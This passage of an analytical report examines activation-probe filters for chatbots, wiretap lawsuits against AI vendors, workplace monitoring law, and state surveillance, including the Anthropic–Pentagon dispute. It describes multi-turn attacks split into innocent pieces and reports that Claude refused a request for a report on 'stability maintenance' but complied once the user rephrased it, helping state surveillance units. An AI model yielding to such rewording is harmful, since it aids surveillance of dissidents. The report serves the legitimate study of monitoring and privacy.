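For example, ψ(policy number, insurance agent) might be 1 and ψ(diagnosis, insurance agent) might be 0. The researchers label each request by whether it is for information with a value of 0, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe's weights give a direction in activation space, and the filter refuses a request whose activations lie too far along that direction.

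A patient attacker might ask for nothing improper in any single message. For such cases, NeuroFilter adds up how far each turn moves the activations in a suspicious direction:

Cₜ = Σₖ (aₖ − aₖ₋₁) · w

Here aₖ is the list of activations after turn k, and w holds the weights of a second probe, trained on these movements. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and three turns contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. No single turn reaches the threshold, but the total of 0.9 exceeds it and triggers a refusal. The intermediate terms cancel out, so the total depends only on the conversation's starting and current activations.

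In tests with multi-turn attacks on an insurance agent, NeuroFilter caught every attack and had almost no false alarms. Llama Guard 4, Meta's text-based filter, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. A third system, which filters the agent's data as well as its messages, missed 2.5% but removed so much information that the agent couldn't complete any harmless task. NeuroFilter added less than a tenth of a millisecond to each request, compared with more than a third of a second for Llama Guard.

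These results probably overstate how well the filter works. For single messages, the insurance test combined only 80 prompts with 200 fictional people. The training and test sets never shared a combination, but they could share a prompt, so a probe may have done well by recognising prompts it had already seen. The multi-turn test was small, and a filter that misses none of 40 attacks could still miss up to 7% in the long run. More encouragingly, the multi-turn filter also caught attackers who used methods absent from its training data, usually within a few turns. Its accuracy was lower on requests split into many innocent-looking pieces, at best a little above 90%.

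Das and Fioretto also found that there is no general direction for "privacy violation". The direction for the insurance agent was almost unrelated to the one for an agent that schedules appointments, and a probe for harmful requests in general was never more than 65% accurate on the insurance test. So someone has to decide what counts as a violation in each setting and label examples accordingly.

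Das and Fioretto leave this task to the deployer, the business that runs the agent. But Nissenbaum's norms are supposed to come from the setting in which people shared the information, and the business is only one party to it. The formula also has no separate place for consent, so the filter may block a request even when a patient wants her insurer to see a diagnosis. The business could also write the norms for its own benefit. A hospital that feared lawsuits could label patients' questions about surgical errors as privacy violations, and the filter would block them.

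## Wiretap lawsuits: when a chat vendor counts as an eavesdropper

A hospital or bank that offers a chatbot usually relies on another company's model, so a customer who thinks she is talking only to her bank may also be sending her words to an AI developer. US courts hearing wiretap lawsuits have had to decide whether such a supplier is the bank's tool or an eavesdropper. The suits concern call-centre software, meeting transcription and website trackers. None of the rulings described here involved probes or activations, but they address questions that matter for probes, such as whether software can eavesdrop and what counts as reading a message.

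### The federal law and California's stricter one

The federal Wiretap Act, as updated by the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), forbids intentionally intercepting calls, conversations or electronic messages. Intercepting a message means acquiring its contents with a device, and one of the main disputes is whether this happened during transmission. The act exempts parties to the conversation and outsiders who have one party's prior consent. Neither exemption applies if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong), as Ruddie explains in *Chatbot privacy lawsuits*, a guide from a compliance vendor.

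California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law, requires consent from everyone in a conversation. Section 631(a) forbids intentional wiretapping, attempting to learn "the contents or meaning" of a message in transit, using anything learned in these ways, and helping someone else do any of this. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation unless all parties agree. If two people are on a call, federal law usually allows an outside company to listen with the consent of either one, but California law requires the consent of both.

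A successful plaintiff under CIPA can get $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damage if that is more. A bank with 10,000 Californian chatbot users could face a claim for $50 million. Ruddie warns that such sums are not reliable estimates, because courts may dispute how to count violations. He cites a review of 284 disputes over companies' use of AI, in which chatbot wiretap cases rose from two in 2021 to 30 in 2025.

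### A tape recorder or a third party

Under section 631, a party to a conversation can't be liable for eavesdropping on it. A vendor hired by a bank therefore tries to show that it is only a tool the bank uses, like a tape recorder.

Federal courts in California use two tests to decide whether a chat vendor is a third-party eavesdropper. Under the extension test, from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the vendor counts as an extension of its client unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), the vendor is a third party if it can use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

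Suppose a vendor transcribes a bank's calls under a contract that allows it to train its models on the transcripts, but it has never done so. The extension test would treat the vendor as the bank's tool, like a tape recorder, because it has not trained on the transcripts, but the capability test could treat it as an eavesdropper because the contract allows it to.

### Ambriz v. Google

Misael Ambriz called the phone company Verizon and spoke first with a "virtual agent" and then with an employee. He alleged that Google supplied the virtual agent through its Cloud Contact Center AI. He also alleged that the software kept running after the employee took over, transcribing the conversation and suggesting replies to the employee, and said he hadn't expected Google to listen.

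In June 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024) because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents when they are running their services. She doubted that Ambriz could fix the complaint but allowed him to amend it. The amended suit included people who had called Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, which are not telephone companies.

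On 10 February 2025 Lin refused to dismiss the new version. She chose the capability test because one clause of section 631(a) already forbids using intercepted information, so the other clauses should not be read to require use. Google's terms let it use call data for its own purposes if its business client gave permission. According to the order, as quoted in FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*, this made it plausible that Google had the capability, "regardless of whether it actually makes use of that data".

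Google also argued that its software had done the listening and that software is not a "person" under the statute. Lin replied that Google is legally a person and had acted through its technology, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Posner's argument that a computer can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient would therefore be a poor defence in her court. Lin also accepted that the software could have read the calls "in transit", because the plaintiffs alleged that it identified callers' intentions in real time. A misuse probe similarly estimates, during an exchange, whether someone wants help with a weapon.

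The capability test is practical for callers, who can read a vendor's terms but can't see what it does with recordings on its own servers. It also addresses function creep early, because a vendor may have to answer for its ability to reuse data before it does so. But almost any company that processes text could reuse it, so the test might expose careful cloud providers to wiretap claims. A vendor would then gain little legal protection by never using the data for its own purposes. The test would be fairer if courts gave real weight to contracts and technical barriers that prevent such use. Lin didn't have to decide how much weight they deserve, because Google's terms didn't rule out such use.

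A second judge, Susan Illston, adopted the capability test in August 2025. A woman who had ordered a Domino's pizza by phone sued ConverseNow, whose AI took the order along with her address and card details. ConverseNow argued that nobody has a privacy interest in pepperoni, an argument Illston called "flippant", according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*. The plaintiff could quote the company's claim that its system learned "by processing millions of live conversations each month", as Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports. But Holland & Knight (2026) finds that courts have ruled both ways on AI vendors and that there is no clear rule yet.

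### The October 2026 ruling

By 2026 the case against Google concerned callers to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google argued that these businesses had told callers about outside providers that record calls (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)). The plaintiffs answered that Google needed its own consent from callers and could not rely on its clients' privacy policies (MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026)).

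On 22 October the court sent the claims of three plaintiffs who had agreements with Verizon, Uber and Discover to private arbitration. Although Google was not a party to those agreements, it could enforce their arbitration clauses under equitable estoppel, which here stops people from suing over matters closely tied to a contract while avoiding its arbitration clause. The court also held that the plaintiffs must show lack of consent, rather than Google having to prove consent as a defence, according to National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION*. The court dismissed the claims over Home Depot calls, according to Eslinger's (2026) *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*.

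The arbitration order decides who will hear the three claims, not whether Google eavesdropped, and nothing in National Law Review's account suggests that the court abandoned the capability test. But the order could matter a great deal for chatbots. If a bank's terms require arbitration, the developer behind its chatbot may be able to rely on those terms too. Disputes about monitoring would then go to private arbitrators, whose decisions don't bind courts.

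### Otter.ai and the uninvited note-taker

Otter.ai makes a program that joins online meetings and transcribes them. Seven people from California, Illinois and Washington allege that Otter recorded them without everyone's consent, kept the recordings and used them to train its speech-recognition models. In response to the section 631 claim, Otter mainly argued that its program is an "invited participant" and works as the host's own recorder.

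Judge Eumi Lee rejected this on 13 August 2026. She decided only that the plaintiffs' account, if true, would support their main claims, and Otter can still contest the facts. National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?* slightly overstates the ruling by describing her as holding that Otter is an eavesdropper because it keeps conversations and uses them for its own commercial purposes. Even so, the ruling is harder for vendors to dismiss than *Ambriz*, because the alleged training on recordings would make Otter a third party even under the extension test.

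The federal claim also survived, which is more surprising because federal law normally requires only one party's consent and the host had presumably agreed to the transcription. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* describes the one-party consent rule as a significant hurdle in a similar suit against Granola, another note-taking app, and expresses doubt that the exception for criminal or tortious purposes will help the plaintiff overcome it. The Otter plaintiffs will still have to win on the federal claim at later stages.

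Lee treated confidentiality under section 632 more strictly. One plaintiff described a call with a medical professional about personal medical information, and his claim went ahead. Two others called their conversations only "private" or "sensitive", which she found insufficient. People who sue over a loss of privacy may therefore have to describe some of what they wanted to keep private.

Otter also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the concrete injury a federal court requires to hear a case. It relied on *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), in which an appeals court compared software that logged clicks and mouse movements on a pet-supply website to a clerk watching shoppers. Lee thought that recording conversations with doctors and financial professionals was quite different. Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that *Popa* undermines suits like *Ambriz*. She has a point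 when a vendor could have misused data but never did, because the plaintiff must then explain what the injury was. Courts may decide, as Lee did, that intercepting private words is enough of an injury, but a score that nobody kept would be a weaker basis for a suit.

### Is an activation the "contents" of a message?

The text someone types into a chatbot is clearly the contents of a communication. No known court ruling decides whether the activations a model computes from that text are also contents.

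The closest ruling concerns website tracking. In September 2026 a court dismissed wiretap claims against Universal Music Investments by two people who alleged that their clicks, full web addresses and device details had reached companies such as Meta and Google. The court distinguished the "contents" of a communication, meaning its substance or intended message, from "record" information about it, according to Mondaq's *California District Court Draws Critical Line Between Browsing Data And “Contents”*. Neither plaintiff claimed to have typed into a search bar or sent a message.

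If the recipient has the model's weights, activations are best understood as an encoded copy of the text. They can contain enough information to reconstruct a prompt exactly, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed with several models. A company could argue that activations are even further from a message than a web address is, because a person can't read them. This argument is weak, because a digital recording is also a list of numbers until software plays it.

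A recipient without the model's weights has a better case that the numbers are not contents, although it may still have a probe that can interpret them. Section 631 protects the "meaning" of a message as well as its contents, and a score for "seeks weapons help" summarises that meaning. A score for "this traffic is automated" would look more like record information. The classification should therefore depend on what the recipient can learn from the numbers, not on their format.

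Another issue is when the vendor reads the message. On 20 October 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a suit over trackers on the legal website FindLaw. He emphasised that a company must do more than intercept a message in transit (National Law Review, *SB 690 IN ACTION*, 2026), and the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that the trackers read or tried to read his communications in transit. Three weeks later another judge let a claim against a laser hair removal chain continue, finding it plausible that Google had read a customer's communications in transit (Clough, *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*, 2026).

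A developer could argue that a prompt has already arrived by the time the model computes activations from it. A plaintiff could respond that the probe works during a live exchange, as Google's software allegedly did during phone calls. The developer's argument is stronger if someone recomputes the activations a week later from a stored transcript, because acquiring a stored message isn't necessarily an interception.

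### Three ways to run a probe

The simplest case is a developer running a probe on its own chatbot. Someone who writes to Claude in Anthropic's app is writing to Anthropic, so the company is a party to the conversation and there is no third party under either test. That should defeat a section 631 claim and, unless the company had a criminal or tortious purpose, a federal claim. Being a party doesn't settle a claim under section 632, which requires everyone's consent to a recording. But a probe that stores nothing doesn't obviously record anything, and a user who types a message knows that the service receives it.

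The developer's position changes when it carries messages between other people. A proposed class action accused Google of using Gemini to track private communications in its email, chat and video services. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 because, among other gaps, the plaintiffs hadn't been specific enough about what data Google had accessed, but allowed them to amend their complaint (Grande, 2026, *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*).

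A developer's probe on a bank's customers is much closer to *Ambriz*, because the customer writes to the bank and the developer supplies the software that answers. If the probe only blocks dangerous answers on the bank's behalf, the developer has a good argument that it is the bank's tool. If the developer uses flags to train new detectors, ban accounts or alert the police, it is serving its own purposes. Good motives don't make it an extension of the bank, because the test depends on whose purposes the vendor serves.

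The capability test would be harder for the developer to pass, since contractual permission to use the conversation may be enough to make it a third party. Technical limits on its access could help. On Amazon's Bedrock service the developer normally has no access to customers' prompts, and under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing it receives only an alert's category and severity. A court would still have to decide whether a company can "use" a conversation when its software reads the text but its staff can't.

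In the third arrangement, a bank runs an open-weight model itself and sends the activations to an outside safety vendor. If the vendor returns a score and deletes everything, it looks like a tape recorder under the extension test. Its position is weaker under the capability test, because it can download the model's weights, as anyone can, and may be able to use them to recover the text from the activations. The bank could reduce the risk by running the vendor's probe on its own machines and keeping the activations there.

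| Arrangement | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's probe on its own chatbot | The developer is already a party | The developer is already a party |
| Developer's probe on a bank's customers | Tool if it serves only the bank; third party if it uses flags for its own ends | Probably a third party if its terms allow it to reuse conversations |
| Outside vendor given activations | Tool if it only returns scores | Probably a third party if it can recover or reuse the text |

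These answers are legal analysis that a court could reject, and they apply mainly to California. Under federal law, the bank's consent would normally protect both the developer and the outside vendor. Some companies also rely on a federal exception for communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. JD Supra's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* describes a suit in which a dental company and its phone provider, RingCentral, cited this exception to defend AI analysis of patients' calls. Safety monitoring might fit the exception better than training on transcripts would, because preventing abuse is part of running a service. But an AI developer would first have to show that it is a provider the exception covers.

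### What terms of service can settle

Consent is the easiest defence when users have accepted terms that describe the monitoring. In November 2026 Meta defeated wiretap claims by people who had bought prescription medicines from a telehealth website with a Meta tracker on it. The plaintiffs admitted accepting Meta's terms, which disclosed that it received information about purchases on other sites, according to National Law Review's *TERMS AND CONDITIONS APPLY* (2026). Few people expect a social network's terms to cover what they buy from a telehealth website, so they can consent by accepting the terms without knowing what will happen.

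The terms may not have to name the monitoring technique. In September another judge found that a Facebook user had authorised Meta's use of his voice data even though its policies never mentioned "voiceprints" (Biometric Update's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). That ruling concerned California's computer-access law, but by the same reasoning a developer could cover probes by stating clearly that it automatically checks conversations for misuse.

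The terms have to cover the actual practice. In 2021 a judge found that Google had told users in its privacy policy that it would collect and use information for targeted advertising, but had not adequately told them that this would include recordings its voice assistant made when they hadn't activated it, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Advances Google Assistant Privacy Case*. Similarly, a user who agrees to a search for weapons requests has not agreed to a probe for depression that feeds an advertising system. At a hearing in October 2026, however, Google argued that callers' consent to recording, given through the businesses' terms, overrides any allegedly improper use, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google Says Consent Bars Claim Calls Illicitly Recorded For AI*. If courts generally adopted that view, a caller who agreed to be recorded for quality control would have agreed to almost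 anything the vendor later did with the recording.

Consent is more doubtful for people who never dealt with the monitoring company. A bank's customer may have accepted the bank's privacy policy without seeing the developer's. If the bank's policy says that an outside AI company analyses chats for safety, that will probably help the developer in California. If it mentions only "service providers", that greatly strengthens the argument the plaintiffs made against Google, that a vendor can't rely on the consent its client obtained. A guest in a recorded meeting may not have accepted anyone's terms. Holland & Knight's *The Wave Continues To Build* (2026) describes such a plaintiff in the Granola case, who says another participant's software recorded her without her knowledge.

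The customer's case may also be dismissed at an early stage. In September 2026 a court dismissed nine claims against Adobe because the plaintiffs had only asserted that they did not consent to its tracking (Mondaq's *HOW TO PLEAD CONSENT*). They had complained that Adobe hides in the background and doesn't publish which sites carry its technology. A customer whose chat goes through a probe has the same difficulty, since she would need to describe a monitor she can't see, run by a company she may never have heard of.

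## Employers and governments as the ones who monitor

An employee who uses an AI model at work usually does so through the employer's account, under terms the employer accepted. If flags go to the employer's own security team, as they do under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the company can keep its secrets from the developer. But this does not protect the employee from the company, which can dismiss her.

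Suppose a nurse asks her hospital's AI assistant what dose of a sedative would be fatal, because a prescription looks wrong to her. Earlier in the conversation she mentioned that she is pregnant and hasn't told her manager. A monitor flags the question, and someone in the hospital's security team opens the transcript. A reviewer at the AI company would also have learned that she is pregnant, but this reviewer works for her employer, which decides her shifts and her contract.

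### What European employers have to do first

Under the GDPR, an employer can rarely use consent as its legal basis for monitoring staff, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. Most companies rely on a legitimate interest instead, such as protecting patients' records, and have to show that the monitoring is necessary and no more intrusive than needed. They must also tell staff about the monitoring and use the data only for purposes compatible with the original one. The hospital could investigate a possible poisoning but couldn't use the pregnancy to decide whose contract to renew.

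The European Court of Human Rights considered an employer's monitoring of messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had asked an engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customer enquiries. It then recorded his messages for just over a week, including some to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life, and fired him for breaking its ban on private use. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his private life, because its judges hadn't properly checked whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages, whether it had a good reason to, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

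A cascade does fairly well on the last point because the security team opens only flagged conversations. An employer that had managers read a random sample would find its monitoring harder to defend. But a vague notice that "AI use may be monitored" may not be enough if colleagues can read the full text.

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that this rule covers any system able to monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that a company could allow employees to use ChatGPT without the council's agreement, because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't see. A system that sends flags and transcripts to the employer would let it see what employees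 do, so it would very probably need the council's agreement.

A works council could use this power to insist that only two named people may open transcripts, or that nobody loses a job because of a flag alone. This is probably the most useful protection the nurse could have, because it applies before anyone reads her conversation. However, it exists only where staff have elected a council. Most employees in the United States have much less protection. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it, but doesn't require anyone to agree to the monitoring.

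### The ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only in these two settings.

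The European Commission's guidelines confine the ban to systems that use biometric data, so it probably doesn't cover a probe that detects anger or despair in the text of employees' chats. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the Commission's examples. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but a system that infers emotions from written text, without biometric data, falls outside the ban. Biometric data does include keystroke patterns (the way someone types), according to the law firm Freshfields.

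| What the system uses | Does the ban apply, as the Commission reads it? |
|---|---|
| An employee's face or tone of voice | Yes |
| The rhythm of an employee's typing | Yes |
| The words an employee typed | No |
| Activations computed from typed words | Probably not |
| Activations computed from a recording of an employee's voice | Probably |
| A customer's tone of voice | No, because the ban protects staff |

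The two rows on activations are inferences from the other examples. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's exception for text would cover almost nothing if writing style made text biometric. An employee could still argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic, and Chen and colleagues did train probes to read age and gender from what people write. Activations computed from speech are different because they can carry the speaker's tone as well as the words.

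A better argument for the employee is that the ban refers to systems that "infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the biometric data requirement from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. Its guidelines don't bind courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the ban covers text. But a court may hesitate to read the ban more broadly than the Commission does when the fines are so large.

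Under the Commission's reading, the ban stops an employer from inferring that someone is miserable from the rhythm of her typing, but not from the sentence "I can't face another week here", even though the sentence is far more revealing. The lawmakers were worried partly that reading emotions from faces and voices is bad science, and that worry applies less to a plain statement.

According to Freshfields, the Commission also applies the ban to inferring intentions. A system that analysed call audio for signs that an employee planned to resign would therefore risk breaching the ban. A probe that looked for the same plan in typed chats probably would not, though the GDPR would still apply. No employer is publicly known to use a probe to detect emotions or plans to resign.

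### Privilege, warrants and stored scores

A government can learn what people tell a chatbot without running a monitor, by demanding records that a company or a user has kept. A court can also make a company keep such records, as a magistrate judge did on 13 May 2025 in the New York Times' suit against OpenAI. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, but most of the users whose chats OpenAI had to keep had no connection with the dispute. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

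Six weeks later another judge in the same New York court, Jed Rakoff, cited that decision in a criminal case. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. The government got about 31 of these exchanges from documents that FBI agents seized when they searched his home with a warrant, not from Anthropic.

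Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. In *Memorandum*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect prompts and answers, use them for training, and disclose them to government authorities even without a subpoena. Rakoff also found that Heppner hadn't sought legal advice from Claude, although he called this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, like an accountant a lawyer hires to help with a case.

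The point about confidentiality matters most for monitoring. A developer that wants to report threats to the police needs a policy that lets it disclose conversations, and on Rakoff's reasoning that policy weakens every user's claim to have spoken in confidence. But the ruling concerned only privilege, not whether the police need a warrant, and the agents in the case had one.

Chatbot conversations are now used in court fairly often. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega summarises a Washington Post review that found chatbot records cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The actual number is probably higher. OpenAI disclosed data on more than 80 accounts to law enforcement in the second half of 2025. Police often find the chats by searching a suspect's phone with the suspect's permission. In one case, they found that a student who had damaged several cars had then asked ChatGPT whether anyone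 could tell it was him.

No prosecutor is publicly known to have demanded a probe's scores. But if a company stores them, they are business records, and a court could probably order the company to produce them. The police might get them more easily than the conversation itself. Under the Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, the police generally need a warrant for the contents of stored messages, but can get many other records with a court order that requires less evidence. Courts haven't settled how this law applies to chatbots. If they treated a score such as "seeks weapons help: 0.93" as a record rather than as contents, the police could learn what a conversation was about without the warrant they would need to read it. This is a further reason to treat such scores as contents.

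People who sue AI companies would want the scores too. The families in Tumbler Ridge could use them to show what OpenAI knew and when. This gives a company a reason not to keep the scores, which helps protect its users' privacy but makes it harder to find out whether the company ignored a danger.

The police could also ask a company to produce new scores. After an arson attack in Denver killed five members of a family in 2020, detectives got a warrant requiring Google to identify everyone who had searched for the address in the days before the fire. The results led them to three teenagers. In 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. A similar warrant could require a chatbot company to run a probe for arson plans on every stored conversation from users in a city. Few people search for any exact address, but a probe would flag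 everyone who scored above its threshold, including crime writers and landlords worried about arson.

### A model that the state runs itself

A state that runs an open-weight model can monitor the model's internal states without a company's cooperation. It could offer the model as a free public chatbot, train probes to detect whatever it wanted to find, and link the scores to citizens' identity numbers. No state is publicly known to do this.

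In the closest documented case, a consultant used Claude to build an interception platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service, according to Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption or VPNs, which hide where internet traffic goes. A language model on the platform's own machines writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

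In this case, a state runs its own model to watch its population. The model reads intercepted communications rather than messages people write to a chatbot, and it isn't known to use probes. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped him from using Claude for further work, but the finished platform kept running because it didn't depend on Claude.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal to act against the account, keep records and inform the authorities. The rules don't specify how to detect illegal use, so a company could use probes, a text monitor or a keyword list.

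Probes would make a state-run system cheaper, but a state can already afford the alternative. Suppose 10 million people have 20 exchanges a day of 1,000 tokens each, or 200 billion tokens. The figures that McKenzie and colleagues give are 16 billion operations per token for a text monitor with 8 billion parameters and 16,000 for a probe:

text monitor: 200 billion × 16 billion = 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a day

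probe: 200 billion × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a day

A modern AI chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 93 days to run the text monitor on one day of the whole population's chats, so 93 such chips could keep up. One chip would finish the probe's work for the same day in eight seconds. But the cost of 93 chips would stop few governments that wanted to read everyone's chats. Probes would matter more to a city police force, or to a government that wanted to look for hundreds of different things at once.

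### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most governments that use advanced AI buy it from a company, which can try to limit how they use it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department but ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded access for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February the government announced that it would treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. It cancelled its contracts with the company and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department of War, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude and who decides how a state may use AI to watch people, not about probes or activations.

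The administration held that elected leaders command the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post saying operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the government argued in court that it couldn't let a private company dictate how it used its tools in an emergency.

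A good deal of surveillance may be lawful, so Anthropic's condition could have restricted the department more than the law already did. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and didn't think it needed a warrant to do so. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the data for devices in the United States. That is too few searches to count as mass surveillance, but the same legal reasoning might allow an AI system to go through all the data every night. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) were mainly concerned about the combination of broad government data collection and AI tools.

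Anthropic sued twice because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, who also heard *Ambriz v. Google*, ruled the first designation unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) reports that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech.

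On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the danger that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain* (2026)).

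This reasoning could also cover a developer's monitor. A probe that blocked an intelligence officer's request would change how the model operates, and one that sent flags to the developer might count as extracting data. Seventeen former security officials warned in October that companies can't keep their safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

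OpenAI agreed to let the Department of War use its models for "all lawful purposes" but keeps them in the cloud, where it runs its own safety systems. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company says this will let it "independently verify" that the department respects OpenAI's red lines, partly by running classifiers. These classifiers are not known to read activations.

Here the developer monitors the government, which is a better check than a promise in a contract. But when an officer asks for a summary of 10,000 text messages, a classifier may be unable to determine whether the senders are foreign soldiers or Americans, or whether a judge approved the collection. It could detect obvious abuse but would miss a request worded carefully enough to look like ordinary intelligence work.

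### State security services as customers

Some state agencies use a commercial model in secret. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found and banned accounts that state-aligned groups and commercial vendors had used for surveillance. They used Claude for analysis or programming, and nothing suggests that they worked with its activations. These findings are Anthropic's own, although a 2023 investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories had described similar products from one of the vendors.

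In China, a police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean summoning them for questioning or watching their movements. A local state security bureau asked for the starting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, and looked for facts it could use as leverage. A single office now did work that had once needed teams of analysts.

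Two Iranian units used Claude to improve a system called Arman, which records people's national identity numbers, beliefs and social media accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer timetable and collected the identities of social media users.

Claude's safeguards stopped some of this. Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent, but complied after the user rephrased the request. It refused the Iranians' explicit requests for profiling but complied with many of their requests for software. A request for a tool that matches phone numbers to names may come from a delivery company or a secret police force, and, as with hacking, the wording may not show which.

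To find these operations, Anthropic had to examine its customers' work closely. It knows what instructions the users wrote and, in one case, which documents they wrote for their superiors. Nearly everyone would approve of examining these operations, but the same powers would let a company study a newspaper's investigation or a political party's plans. Anthropic also says it shared intelligence with authorities "as appropriate", and it chose those authorities itself.

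### Warrants and the case for state use

Governments have good reasons to want such tools. They need to detect spies and thieves who use AI on government networks, and they can hardly leave all of that to a supplier. The police also investigate attacks that a developer never notices.

A probe could reduce how much the police read when they have a warrant. Suppose a judge lets them search a bombing suspect's 4,000 conversations with an AI model. Without a probe, officers might read all of them, including those about his marriage. A probe for explosives could select 60, and the officers would not read the rest. They might miss a relevant conversation, but they could ask the judge for permission to look further.

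This use is acceptable because the police already suspect somebody and a judge has approved the search. A state that runs the same probe on everyone does so without either safeguard. Its mistakes are also worse than a company's, since it can arrest people, stop them at the border or take away their jobs, and citizens can't change their government as easily as they can stop using a chatbot. If officials later retarget the probe at protesters, the first people it flags may be those who would object.

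### Should only developers have these tools?

A simple answer to the danger of state abuse is to let only developers run probes. A developer can close a user's account but can't imprison the user, and it has a commercial reason not to frighten its users. If a government has to ask a developer for help, the developer may refuse, as Anthropic did.

The main objection is that this gives a few unelected private firms a great deal of power. EFF, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but shares part of the Pentagon's complaint. It doesn't want "closed-door contract negotiations" between the military and an AI company to determine how much surveillance people face. The Pentagon concludes that the government should decide, while EFF wants Congress to pass privacy laws that bind both sides, so that the public doesn't depend on the "whims of private companies".

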